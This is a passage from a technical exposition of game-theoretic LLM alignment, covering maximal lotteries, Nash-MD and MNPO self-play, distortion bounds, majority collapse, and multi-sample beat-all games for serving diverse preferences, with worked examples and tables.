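In the running example, a beats b, b beats c, c beats a, and all three beat d, each time with a margin of 1/3. A maximal lottery p must not lose on average to an opponent who always writes a, always writes b or always writes c. This gives three conditions:

- Against a: p(c) ≥ p(b) + p(d)
- Against b: p(a) ≥ p(c) + p(d)
- Against c: p(b) ≥ p(a) + p(d)

Adding them gives 0 ≥ 3p(d), so p(d) is zero. The conditions then require the other three probabilities to be equal, so the only maximal lottery assigns probability 1/3 to each of a, b and c.

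However, d has the higher total reward. It gives each source 0.55, slightly more than the lottery's 0.533. The lottery still beats d by two to one, because two of the three sources prefer whichever response it draws. The majority margin depends on how many sources prefer a response, not on how much they prefer it.

The lottery is useful because nobody may know the scores. The sources would make the same comparisons whatever score between 0 and 0.6 they all gave d. If only this score is unknown, the lottery guarantees each source an expected score of 0.533, at most 11 per cent less than the best policy would give. Always writing d could give them almost nothing. The lottery also doesn't assume that one point of reward is worth the same to every source. But a developer with reliable scores on a common scale would discard useful information by using the lottery.

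The size of a majority still affects the lottery. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If 60 per cent of sources prefer a to b, 60 per cent prefer b to c, and 60 per cent prefer c to a, each response has a probability of one third. If the majority for a over b grows to 80 per cent, the lottery becomes 20 per cent a, 20 per cent b and 60 per cent c. Response c gains because only b beats it, and b is now a weaker choice.

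Munos and colleagues point out that, in a cycle like this, a small change in the population changes the lottery only slightly. The same change can make a policy that maximises a pooled reward switch entirely from one response to another. Adding an exact duplicate of b to the running example splits b's one-third probability between the two copies and changes nothing else, whereas it broke the tie in the Borda count. The effect of adding a near-copy is less predictable. If 51 per cent of sources preferred the near-copy to b, and the two did equally well against everything else, the near-copy would take the whole third.

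### Training by self-play

Linear programming finds a maximal lottery for a short list of responses. A language model can write too many responses to list, so developers use self-play, in which the model competes against versions of itself. In the simplest form, each round changes the probability of every response according to its win rate against the current policy:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp(γ · P(y ≻ πₜ)),

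where γ is the step size. The standard measure of progress is the duality gap,

max P(π₁ ≻ π) − min P(π ≻ π₂),

where the maximum is over all policies π₁ and the minimum over all policies π₂. The gap is zero only if no policy beats π. In the running example, it is 0.33 for a policy that always writes a, the same for one that always writes d, and zero for the even lottery.

Suppose training starts with a at 50 per cent and b and c at 25 per cent each, which gives a gap of 0.083. Against this policy, a wins 50 per cent of the time, b 46 per cent and c 54 per cent, so the update moves probability from b to c. Once c is common, b does well because it beats c, and once b is common, a does well because it beats b. The policy keeps circling, and each update moves it slightly further from the even lottery. But with suitable step sizes, the average of all the policies so far approaches the even lottery,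 which is called average-iterate convergence.

For standard no-regret methods, the gap of the average policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. Faster methods use the latest win rates to predict the next ones, and their gap shrinks in proportion to 1/T. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, from September 2026, uses one of these faster methods without retraining the model. It samples N responses to a prompt, estimates the preference between each pair and runs self-play over the sampled responses. The number of rounds needed grows with log N and in inverse proportion to the permitted error.

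The final gap is at most 5εC, where ε is the preference model's typical error and C is one divided by the probability of the least likely response under the original model. The paper proves that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. The bound is useful for a short list of plausible answers but uninformative for open-ended text, where some responses are extremely unlikely, which makes C very large.

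Averaging is easy for a list of N probabilities but impractical for a large neural network, because the developer would have to store many past versions and sample from them. Munos and colleagues therefore want the last policy itself to converge. They add a KL penalty for each player, so that policy π's payoff against π′ is

P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π₀).

This game has exactly one equilibrium π\*, which satisfies

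π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π\*)/τ).

In the running example with τ = 0.05 and a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium policy outputs each of a, b and c 32.9 per cent of the time and d 1.2 per cent.

Their algorithm, Nash-MD, changes the opponent. At each step, it mixes the current policy with the reference policy:

π̃ₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1 − γτ) · π₀(y)^(γτ).

It then updates from this mixture, using win rates against the mixture:

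πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ π̃ₜ(y) · exp(γ · P(y ≻ π̃ₜ)).

Each round multiplies the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy by at most 1 − γτ, then adds at most 2γ². The factor 1 − γτ comes from the pull towards the reference policy, which stops the circling. The 2γ² term is the error from taking a finite step, so the steps must shrink over time. With step size γ = 2/(τ(t + 2)) at round t, the divergence after T rounds is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

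At τ = 0.05, this bound falls to 0.1 only after about 32,000 rounds, though training may converge much sooner. A weaker penalty makes the guarantee much worse. Unlike the bound for MTPO, a related last-iterate method for multi-turn conversations, this one doesn't depend on the rarest response's probability. Both bounds apply to policies that can adjust the probability of each response separately, which a neural network can't do.

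Munos and colleagues tested a neural version of Nash-MD on text summarisation, varying how much of the original model went into the opponent. The language model PaLM 2 Large judged the summaries. With a weight of one-eighth on the original model, the trained policy won 59 per cent of comparisons against a policy trained by pure self-play and 84 per cent against one trained only to beat the original model. It also won 60 per cent against standard RLHF, but Munos and colleagues warn against reading much into that result, because the two methods relied on different learned models and they had not tuned the settings.

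### How much average reward the comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a method can lose because it doesn't know how strongly sources prefer one response to another. Each source i gives every response a utility uᵢ(y) between 0 and 1 and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(η(uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(y′))). The sharpness η sets how reliably a source picks the response it values more. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, over all populations of sources, between the highest average utility any policy could achieve and the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that the method can lose half the achievable average utility.

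Noisy answers help because they carry some information about the intensity of preferences. A source often picks the worse of two responses when it values them almost equally, but rarely when it strongly prefers one. If the sources in the running example answered this way, d would be the Condorcet winner for every sharpness η below about 3.5. Nash learning would then choose d, which also has the highest total reward. When η is about 3.5, a source still picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 about 97 per cent of the time. When η is higher, d loses to each of the other three, and the maximal lottery is again an even mixture of a, b and c.

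Without a KL penalty, Nash learning has a distortion of exactly

D(η) = (η/2) · (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η)),

which is close to η/2 unless η is small. A pooled reward model, which picks the Borda winner, has a distortion of at most D(η)². For large η its distortion is at least about η, so the true worst case lies somewhere between order η and order η².

| Sharpness η | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | Pooled reward, upper bound |
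|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof for Nash learning is short. The logistic curve lies between two straight lines over the range of possible utilities. If U is a policy's average utility, this gives

P(π ≻ π′) − 1/2 ≤ η · (U(π)/4 − ℓ · U(π′)), where ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η.

The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every policy, including the one with the highest average utility. The left side is therefore at least zero when π is the Nash policy and π′ is that best policy. The best policy's utility can then be at most 1/(4ℓ) = D(η) times the Nash policy's. The Borda winner beats only the average opponent, so the argument for a pooled reward model uses the inequality twice, which squares the bound.

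No method can guarantee a distortion below D(η) when there are many responses and each source supplies one anonymous comparison. Suppose η = 5 and about 2.5 per cent of sources value one special response at 1 and the rest at 0, while all other sources value it at 0 and the rest at 0.01. Every pair of responses then splits the population evenly, so the comparisons don't reveal which response is special, even though its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other.

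A KL limit greatly widens the gap between the methods. Gölz and colleagues describe a case where annotators nearly always compare responses a and b with a third response, c, which the reference policy almost never produces. Most sources get slight value from a and none from b, but a tiny group loves b. That group is just large enough for b to beat c more often than a does, so the reward model scores b above a. The KL limit keeps the policy from producing c often, so it produces b, and the distortion grows exponentially with η.

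Nash learning compares a and b directly and keeps its bound of D(η), measured against policies that stay at least as close to the reference policy. The bad case for RLHF depends on a large mismatch between the compared responses and those the model normally writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be if the compared responses come from the reference policy.

These bounds concern only average utility, so a policy with low distortion may still give a minority nothing. They also assume that a utility between 0 and 1 means the same for every source, and that all sources answer with Bradley–Terry noise of the same sharpness. As sources become perfectly consistent, η grows without limit and the guarantee disappears. The analysis treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out errors from generalising across prompts. If each source supplies several linked comparisons, the lower bound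 applies only to rules that rarely choose a response that loses to all the others. Methods that use those links might do better.

### Collapse onto a bare majority

The main objection to Nash learning is that a 51 per cent majority can decide everything. Suppose 51 per cent of sources score responses x, y and z at 1, 0.9 and 0, while the other 49 per cent score them at 0, 0.9 and 1. If each source always picks the response it scores higher, x is the Condorcet winner, and Nash learning without a KL penalty always outputs x. The 49 per cent then get 0, although y would give every source 0.9. Without the penalty, Nash learning randomizes between responses only when there is no Condorcet winner, however large the minority is.

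Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask whether a different payoff could solve this. They replace the win probability t = P(y ≻ y′) with a function Ψ(t) and study the resulting equilibrium. The game always selects a Condorcet winner, if there is one, exactly when Ψ(t) is below Ψ(1/2) for every t under one half and at least Ψ(1/2) for every t above it. Errors in the estimated size of a majority therefore don't affect this property, as long as the preference model correctly identifies which response the majority prefers. For the same reason, a game with this property selects a Condorcet winner whether it wins its comparisons with 51 per cent or 99 per cent.

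A stronger property, Smith consistency, requires the policy to write only responses from the Smith set. For functions that are continuous at one half, this also requires

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t.

The win probability t and its log-odds, log(t/(1 − t)), both meet this condition. If the population follows the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds payoff is r(y) − r(y′), and the game becomes ordinary reward maximisation.

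Shi and colleagues warn that some preference models used in practice do not guarantee that P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) add up to one, so the trained policy may write responses outside the Smith set. One example is a model that favours whichever response comes first. Developers can make the two probabilities add up to one by scoring each pair in both orders and averaging.

Smith consistency doesn't protect a minority when the Smith set contains only one response. Preference matching is a more demanding goal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it means that the policy writes y with probability proportional to exp(r(y)). With two responses and a 51 per cent majority, the policy would write them 51 and 49 per cent of the time. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff function makes this target policy the only equilibrium for every population. The theorem covers payoffs that depend only on the ratio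 of the two responses' target probabilities, give every response the same constant against itself, and don't change with the number of responses.

A developer who knew the number of possible responses, n, could remove the obstacle by setting the payoff to −π(y′)/π(y) for two different responses y and y′, and to n − 1 for a response against itself, where π is the target policy. But nobody knows how many responses a language model could give to a prompt. The impossibility applies to games of this form and not to every alignment method, since a modified RLHF objective achieves preference matching under the Bradley–Terry model.

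A KL penalty softens the collapse. If the reference policy produces two responses equally often, the regularised equilibrium policy produces the majority's preferred response with odds of exp((P − 1/2)/τ) to 1, where P is the majority's share. At τ = 0.05, a 51 per cent majority gets its response 55 per cent of the time, and a 60 per cent majority gets it 88 per cent of the time. At τ = 0.25, these frequencies fall to 51 and 60 per cent, almost exactly in proportion to the majority's share.

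This depends on the reference policy giving the options equal probability. If it produced the majority's choice only 10 per cent of the time, a 51 per cent majority at τ = 0.25 would raise that to just 10.4 per cent. The penalty keeps the trained policy close to the reference policy, whose probabilities may have little to do with how many sources hold each view.

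## Nash learning with three or more policies and one shared population preference

Like a KL penalty, adding policies to the game might keep a bare majority from deciding everything. A policy that faces several rivals might do better by mixing its responses, even when a majority prefers one response. Whether it does depends on how the game scores each policy.

Suppose n policies each write one response to the same prompt, and the same population judges them all. In what we can call the averaging game, policy i earns its average win rate against the others:

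uᵢ = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ P(πᵢ ≻ πⱼ), summing over every j other than i.

In the beat-all game, it earns the probability that a random source prefers its response to all the other responses at once:

uᵢ = P(yᵢ ≻ yⱼ for every j other than i).

Apart from ties, the two games are the same for n = 2 but differ for n = 3. In the running example, suppose policy i writes d and the other two policies write a and b. One third of the sources prefer d to a, and one third prefer d to b, so policy i's payoff in the averaging game is 1/3. But every source prefers either a or b to d, so its payoff in the beat-all game is 0.

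### Averaging win rates leaves the solution unchanged

If every other policy plays a maximal lottery p, the average win rate of any policy π is P(π ≻ p), which is at most one half. Playing p gives exactly one half, so no policy can gain by deviating. The two-policy solution therefore remains an equilibrium for any n, as Cai and Zheng observe. The same argument works if each policy's objective includes a KL penalty, with the penalised two-policy equilibrium in place of p.

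Without the penalty, there is usually no other equilibrium. Any policy can guarantee an average win rate of at least one half by playing a maximal lottery. The n policies' average win rates always average one half, so in equilibrium each is exactly one half. No response can then win more than half the time against the average of a policy's opponents, so this average is a maximal lottery. If only one maximal lottery exists, the average of the opponents is the same whichever policy we leave out, so every policy must equal that lottery.

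In the running example, each policy would choose a, b and c with equal probability, whether there are three policies or thirty. If 51 per cent of sources prefer one response to all others, every policy always writes that response.

### The MNPO objective and update

Wu and colleagues presented Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization (MNPO) at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Its definition and its training update belong to different games. The definition uses a one-against-group preference, as in the beat-all game, minus the usual KL penalty. To model such comparisons, the paper introduces the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to several responses:

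P(yᵢ ≻ the others) = exp(r(yᵢ)) / Σ exp(r(yⱼ)), summing over all n responses.

The update, however, averages pairwise win rates:

πᵢ,ₜ₊₁(y) ∝ [Π πⱼ,ₜ(y)]^(1/(n − 1)) · exp((η/(n − 1)) Σ P(y ≻ πⱼ,ₜ)),

where the product and the sum run over every j other than i. The first factor is the geometric mean of the opponents' current policies. The second raises the probability of responses that do well against those opponents on average, and η is the learning rate.

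If every source had the same reward function, the mismatch would matter little, because the highest-reward response would be the best reply in both games. When sources disagree, a response such as d can have a fairly good average without ever winning against the group.

If all n policies start as copies of the reference policy, the geometric mean of any n − 1 of them is also the reference policy, and the average of their n − 1 identical win rates is just that win rate. The update therefore doesn't depend on n and is the same as the self-play update for two policies. The policies are still identical after the first round, so this is true in every later round too. Running the update with eight players would produce eight copies of the policy that two players produce.

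### Convergence in games made of pairwise contests

Wu and colleagues state that the average of the policies over T rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium, with an error proportional to 1/√T. They rely on no-regret learning. A player's regret is how much more it would have scored by playing the best single policy in hindsight, and a method is no-regret if its average regret per round goes to zero.

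With three or more players, no-regret play generally leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint distribution of play from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed policy. The players' choices may be correlated, as if they followed a shared signal, whereas in a Nash equilibrium each player randomises independently. *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games* (2021) explains that researchers usually settle for this weaker equilibrium in general games because Nash equilibria are hard to compute. Even when the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, no-regret play among three or more players may not lead to a Nash equilibrium.

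The averaging game has more structure because it splits into pairwise contests. For such games, Cai and colleagues prove in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* that any coarse correlated equilibrium yields a Nash equilibrium. To find it, we only need to record how often each player chooses each response in the correlated equilibrium, then let the players randomise independently at those frequencies.

To prove this, let wᵢ be player i's average payoff in the coarse correlated equilibrium. By definition, no fixed response would have earned player i more than wᵢ. In a game made of pairwise contests, a fixed response's average payoff depends only on how often each opponent chooses each response, not on any correlation between opponents. The limit wᵢ therefore still holds if the players randomise independently with the same frequencies. The total payoff is also unchanged, so each player must earn exactly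 wᵢ. Since no player can earn more by switching to another response, these independent strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

This theorem supports the convergence claim for the averaging game but not for the one-against-group objective in MNPO's definition, which doesn't split into pairs. The regret argument also has a gap. Wu and colleagues treat their update as mirror descent, a standard no-regret method, but mirror descent starts each step from the player's own last policy, while MNPO starts from the geometric mean of the opponents' policies. The two starting points are the same if all the players are identical, and the guarantee is then the familiar one for two policies.

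The guarantee also concerns an average over many rounds, while the experiments run three rounds and keep the last policy. Other methods can make the last policy converge in games made of pairwise contests. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) shows that the sum of the players' regrets in such games is never negative, and uses this property in its convergence analysis.

### A loss without the normalising constant

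To apply the update exactly, a developer would have to add up a quantity over every possible response so that the new probabilities sum to one. This is impossible for a language model, but the constant cancels if we compare two responses. Define

h(π, y, y′) = log(π(y)/π(y′)) − (1/(n − 1)) Σ log(πⱼ,ₜ(y)/πⱼ,ₜ(y′)).

For the exact update, h equals η times the difference between the average win rates of y and y′. Training can minimise the squared gap between h and this value, and Wu and colleagues prove that only the exact update brings this loss to zero.

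Estimating the win rates would still take many comparisons, so a further step replaces them with a constant. The developer draws two responses from the current policy, asks the preference model which is better, and minimises

E[(h(π, y⁺, y⁻) − c)²],

where y⁺ is the better response and y⁻ the other. A response with a high win rate appears more often as y⁺, so the constant target produces the right differences on average. With η multiplying the win rates, as in the update above, c should be η/2. The paper's value of 1/(2η) fits a convention in which η divides them.

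This replacement works only if the opponent is the current policy, because comparing two samples from the current policy shows how well each does against that policy, not against some other opponent.

### Past checkpoints as players

A single training run produces only one current policy, so Wu and colleagues use its earlier versions as the other players. Their time-dependent version of MNPO, which produced the results below, replaces the equal weights in h with adjustable ones:

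log(π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)) − Σ λⱼ log(πₜ₋ⱼ(y⁺)/πₜ₋ⱼ(y⁻)),

where πₜ₋ⱼ is the policy from j rounds ago and λⱼ is its weight. Both responses still come from the current policy. If the policy could adjust each response's probability separately, minimising the squared loss with a constant target c would give

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ Π πₜ₋ⱼ(y)^λⱼ · exp(2c · P(y ≻ πₜ)).

The old checkpoints act as extra reference policies, although they are called opponents. They appear only in the product, so the new policy moves towards them, and none of their responses is used in a comparison.

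Another variant in the paper uses other companies' or researchers' language models as the opponents. Wu and colleagues show that its loss corresponds to maximising a reward minus a KL penalty for diverging from each of those models. They compare this to knowledge distillation, in which a model learns to imitate its teachers.

The paper counts players the same way. It treats DPO as a two-player method because DPO has one reference policy. It treats INPO, a self-play method for the two-policy game, as a three-player method because INPO stays close to both the current policy and the original one.

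### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues trained Google's language model Gemma-2-9B for three iterations, using new prompts in each. They used the reward model ArmoRM to select the better responses during training and GPT-5-mini to judge the final models. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard give the percentage of comparisons in which the judge rates a model's answer above a fixed baseline's, and AlpacaEval corrects for answer length. MT-Bench gives a score out of ten.

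| | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.15 | 44.97 | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.35 | 45.63 | 6.87 |
| SPPO (two-policy self-play) | 55.97 | 43.89 | 6.86 |
| INPO (two-policy self-play) | 56.09 | 48.03 | 6.95 |
| MNPO | 57.27 | 52.26 | 7.03 |

On AlpacaEval, MNPO scored 53.32 with one player, 54.34 with two, 57.27 with three and 57.42 with four. MNPO also outscored INPO with Llama-3-8B as the starting model, by 42.94 to 41.48. Over three runs on Gemma, its lead over INPO was 1.0 points with GPT-5-mini as judge, 1.4 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with an older version of GPT-4. The standard deviations were below 0.2 with GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1, and between 0.9 and 1.6 with the older GPT-4.

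Results on academic tests were closer. MNPO averaged 71.1 on instruction following, knowledge and common sense, against 70.3 for INPO. On mathematics and coding, it averaged 48.1 against INPO's 47.1. MNPO solved only one of the 30 problems in the AIME mathematics competition (3.33 per cent), while all the baselines solved none.

### Why the scores might have risen

A third player should bring no benefit at the equilibrium of the averaging game, so something else must explain the gains. Majority cycles are an unlikely explanation because ArmoRM gives each response a single score, and preferences based on a single score can't form a cycle.

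The additional reference policies are a better candidate explanation. A policy that stays close to several earlier versions changes more slowly, much as it would under a stronger KL penalty. This could stop it from exploiting ArmoRM's errors, which GPT-5-mini would not reward. INPO also has two reference policies, and its score of 56.09 is about 60 per cent of the way from the two-player score to the three-player score. The fourth player had little chance to help because the paper allows at most t + 1 players in iteration t, so it could enter only in the last of the three iterations.

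Tuning could also have contributed. Wu and colleagues searched over six values for each of two history weights and five for η, and report that the best settings vary between models and iterations. For INPO, they used the settings from its original paper. An equally thorough search for INPO would help separate the effect of tuning from that of the extra checkpoints.

Cai and Zheng accept that varied opponents improve MNPO's results in practice, but point out that the variety also breaks the game's symmetry. Training then no longer solves the game that Wu and colleagues define.

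### Beating every rival at once

Cai and Zheng analyse the beat-all game and apply it to a model that writes k responses to a prompt and lets the user pick one. They ask how often a random source will like at least one of the k responses as much as a rival policy's single response. If the rival's response is already among the k, this counts as a success.

To find a good policy for this purpose, Cai and Zheng use a game with k + 1 players. Each player writes one response and wins if a random source strictly prefers it to the other k, so a player who duplicates another's response can't win with it. In a symmetric equilibrium, all the players use the same policy, π\*. Cai and Zheng prove that k independent samples from π\* succeed with probability at least k/(k + 1) against every rival.

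The proof takes three steps:

1. A symmetric equilibrium exists, because the game treats all players alike and each player's payoff is linear in its own probabilities.
2. If all k + 1 players draw from π\*, each has the same chance of writing the source's favourite response. At most one response can be strictly best, so each player wins with probability at most 1/(k + 1).
3. In equilibrium, no rival policy can do better than π\* does against k copies of π\*. Every rival therefore wins with probability at most 1/(k + 1).

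So two samples are enough for 67 per cent, four for 80 per cent and nine for 90 per cent, regardless of how much the sources disagree or how many responses are possible. A policy that picked uniformly from a million responses would need about 1.1 million samples to guarantee 67 per cent, because every source might have the same favourite and the policy would have to draw it.

No method can guarantee more than k/(k + 1) for every population. Suppose there are m responses and all possible rankings of them are equally common. A policy that writes k responses must include some response y with probability at most k/m. Whenever it leaves y out, at least 1/(k + 1) of the sources prefer y to all the responses it did write. Its success rate against y is therefore at most

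k/(k + 1) · (1 + 1/m).

For two samples and 100 responses, this is 67.3 per cent, barely above the guarantee of 66.7.

### Condorcet winning sets

Voting theorists have long studied how to choose k candidates, here responses, so that few voters prefer any given outsider to all k. A set of candidates is a Condorcet winning set if, for each candidate outside it, at most half the voters prefer that candidate to every member. A Condorcet winner forms such a set alone. In the running example, any two of a, b and c form one. If the set is {a, b}, only source 3 prefers c to both, and no source prefers d to both.

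Earlier work on fair committees implied that 32 candidates are always enough. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) reduced this to six, and *A few good choices* (2025) to five. *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (2026) gives a short proof that some set of at most k candidates limits the share of voters who prefer any one outsider to

the smallest value of 1 − t + tᵏ for t between 0 and 1.

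The proof draws k candidates from a suitable lottery. It counts a voter as covered if they rank at least one of the k high enough. Some draw leaves at most a share tᵏ of the voters uncovered. Covered voters who still prefer a given outsider make up at most a share 1 − t of the electorate. For k = 5, the best t is about 0.67, and the two bounds add up to 46.5 per cent.

The next table compares this bound for a fixed set with the bound for samples from Cai and Zheng's equilibrium policy. Each cell gives the largest share of sources that might prefer an outside response.

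| Responses | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed set | 75% | 61.5% | 46.5% | 30.3% |
| Random samples, on average | 33.3% | 25% | 16.7% | 9.1% |

The random policy's bound is easier to meet because it applies to the average over many draws, and a particular draw may be worse. A bound on the average is reasonable for a model that answers the same kind of prompt many times, but less so for a committee that voters elect once.

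Cai and Zheng also adapt the voting results to a policy that chooses its k responses jointly. The game has only two players, one who writes k responses and one who writes a single response. If the first player knew the opponent's policy, it could draw k independent samples from that policy and succeed with probability at least k/(k + 1). By the minimax theorem, some joint policy therefore achieves at least this probability against every opponent. But with k = 3 and 100 possible answers, a joint policy must assign probabilities to a million ordered triples. The beat-all game needs only an ordinary policy, from which the developer can draw the k samples in parallel.

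### An 80/20 population

Suppose 80 per cent of sources prefer response A, 20 per cent prefer B, and users see two responses. The game has three players, who share a policy that writes A with probability p. A player who writes A wins only when both others write B and the source prefers A, which happens with probability 0.8(1 − p)². A player who writes B wins with probability 0.2p². Neither response can have an advantage in equilibrium, so these probabilities are equal and p = 2/3.

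Each response then wins 8.9 per cent of the time, so two samples succeed at least 91.1 per cent of the time against any rival. Two-policy Nash learning always produces A, so its second sample is another copy of A, and it succeeds only 80 per cent of the time against B.

| Samples | Equilibrium probability of A | Success rate | General guarantee | Two-policy Nash learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 91.1% | 66.7% | 80% |
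| 3 | 61% | 95.4% | 75% | 80% |
| 5 | 57% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 80% |
| 10 | 53% | 99.96% | 90.9% | 80% |

A policy that always writes A meets the general guarantee for up to four samples, so meeting the guarantee doesn't require serving this minority. With a 51 per cent majority, Nash learning stays at 51 per cent for any number of samples, while the equilibrium policy reaches 87.5 per cent with two samples.

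The variety is a disadvantage if the user sees only one response. The policy for two samples writes B a third of the time, although most people prefer A. If identical responses count as half a win, one sample from this policy wins only 40 per cent of the time against a policy that always writes A. Cai and Zheng prove that a policy with the k/(k + 1) guarantee still succeeds with probability at least ℓ/(k + 1) when the user sees only ℓ < k responses. This holds because each extra sample adds no more, on average, to the probability of success than the one before it.

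The result also depends on how the game treats duplicates. Suppose that when several players write the source's favourite response, one of them wins at random. If all three players write A, each wins a third of the time, while a player who switched to B would win only 20 per cent of the time. The symmetric equilibrium is then to always write A, so the policy no longer serves the minority. With three players and two possible responses, the equilibrium policy under this rule includes the minority's choice only if the minority is larger than one third. The general guarantee holds under either rule, but the gain from 80 to 91.1 per cent comes from giving duplicates no reward.

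In the running example, the equal lottery over a, b and c is a symmetric equilibrium of the three-player game. Two samples from it succeed at least 81 per cent of the time. Each source gets an average reward of 0.756 if it picks its favourite of the two, compared with 0.55 from d, so a compromise response is less valuable when users can choose. Two-policy Nash learning finds the same lottery here, because the majority cycle already prevents it from putting all its probability on one response.

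The beat-all game needs more information than Nash learning does, because pairwise proportions don't determine how often a response beats two others at once. We saw that the majorities in the running example also fit a population in which a third of the sources rank d first. Against two samples from the equal lottery, d wins 11 per cent of the time in the original population and 33 per cent in the alternative one, where the equal lottery is no longer an equilibrium. A developer would need either annotators who pick the best of three responses or a model of each source's full ranking.

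### What self-play guarantees in the beat-all game

For k greater than 1, the beat-all game doesn't split into pairwise contests, and no general theorem guarantees that no-regret self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium. Cai and Zheng prove a weaker result for the case where every player applies the same gradient step, which slightly raises the probability of responses that beat k samples of the current policy. If a step leaves the policy unchanged, that policy is a symmetric equilibrium. Training has therefore reached an equilibrium if it converges, but it may never converge.

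The other result doesn't require training to settle. The developer stores the policies from all T rounds, picks one at random for each prompt and draws all k samples from it. This succeeds with probability at least

k/(k + 1) − Regret/T.

In each round, a player who faces k copies of its own policy wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time, and low regret means no fixed rival could have done much better on average. The success rate is therefore close to optimal even if the policies keep cycling. Standard methods need on the order of 1/ε² rounds to reach an error of ε, and storing a version of a large language model from each one would be impractical.

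Symmetry matters because some asymmetric equilibria of the game carry no useful guarantee. Suppose every source prefers A to B, and three players write A, A and B. The player who writes B never wins, but switching to A would not help because the others already write it. Training one shared policy rules out such equilibria.

### Rivals that also write several responses

A rival may also offer the user several responses. If it offers ℓ responses, chosen in any way, each beats all k samples from the equilibrium policy with probability at most 1/(k + 1). The rival therefore wins with probability at most ℓ/(k + 1), and the equilibrium policy succeeds with probability at least (k + 1 − ℓ)/(k + 1). For example, five samples succeed against three responses at least half the time. No method can guarantee more than k/(k + ℓ), which is 62.5 per cent in this example, and Cai and Zheng leave the gap between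 the two bounds open.

The gap closes if the rival must also draw independent samples from a single policy. Let p be the model's policy and q the rival's, and let Φ(p, q) be the probability that the best of k samples from p is at least as good as the best of ℓ samples from q. For a fixed source and a fixed set of rival samples, the model fails only if all k of its samples are worse than the rival's best. This has probability zᵏ, where z is the probability that a single sample from p is worse. Since z is linear in p, the success rate 1 − zᵏ is concave in p. A similar argument shows that Φ is convex in q. Concavity in p and convexity in q are enough for a minimax theorem, even though neither player's payoff is linear any more.

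If both sides use the same policy, all k + ℓ samples are equally likely to be the source's favourite, so the favourite is one of the model's k samples with probability k/(k + ℓ). Some policy therefore guarantees at least this probability, and no policy can guarantee more for every population.

With ℓ = 1, this reduces the original problem to a two-player game, so methods that make the last policy converge can be used again. A developer can still train a single policy, even though the two sides have different numbers of samples. If ties go to a random sample, then whenever the two policies are equal, a change that helps one side hurts the other by the same amount, so both get the same training step and stay equal. Cai and Zheng propose using COMAL, an algorithm that repeatedly solves the game with a KL penalty and then makes the result the new reference policy. COMAL is proven to converge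 eventually, but the proof gives no rate.

Random tie-breaking again has the drawback that, in the 80/20 population with two samples, the only optimal policy always writes A. Counting ties as successes for the model restores the mixture of two-thirds A and one-third B, but the rival's optimal policy is then one-third A and two-thirds B, so the developer has to train two policies instead of one.

Cai and Zheng have not tested these methods on language models. The guarantees assume that somebody picks the right one of the k responses. Users may not want to read several answers to every question, and a model that chooses for them will sometimes choose wrongly.

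## Equilibria when each policy has its own reward source

The guarantees for games with several policies assumed that one population judges every response. If each policy has its own source instead, and its payoff is its average win rate, policy i maximises

(1/(n − 1)) · Σ Pᵢ(πᵢ ≻ πⱼ) − τ · KL(πᵢ ‖ π₀), summing over every j other than i,

where Pᵢ is the preference of source i alone. The win rates no longer have a constant sum, so the game is general-sum. With a weighted sum, the developer sets the trade-off between the sources, but here the outcome is whatever the policies settle into.

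### Sources with a clear favourite

Many of these games are easy to solve because each policy has a dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever its opponents do. If source i has a reward function rᵢ and answers with Bradley–Terry noise, it prefers y to y′ with probability Pᵢ(y ≻ y′) = σ(rᵢ(y) − rᵢ(y′)). This probability increases with rᵢ(y) for any y′, so without a KL penalty, policy i's dominant strategy is the response that source i scores highest. The same is true if the source always picks the response it scores higher.

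In the running example, policy 1 writes a, policy 2 writes b and policy 3 writes c, and each policy's best choice is the same whatever the others write. With τ = 0.05 and a uniform reference policy, each still writes the response its own source rewards most 99.3 per cent of the time. Training each policy separately on its own source would raise this to 99.95 per cent, so competition changes what the policies write very little.

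A policy's opponents matter more if its reward source is a group whose majority preferences form a cycle, or if its reward also depends on what the other policies write.

### Three kinds of equilibrium

Suppose two policies answer the same prompt for two groups of users, and everyone sees both answers. In each group, majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. A group gets 2 points if its own policy's answer wins the majority vote and 1 point if the other policy's answer wins. If the answers are identical, both groups get 0, because the second answer adds nothing. Each cell below gives the points for group 1, then group 2.

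| | Policy 2 writes a | Policy 2 writes b | Policy 2 writes c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 writes a | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Policy 1 writes b | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Policy 1 writes c | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

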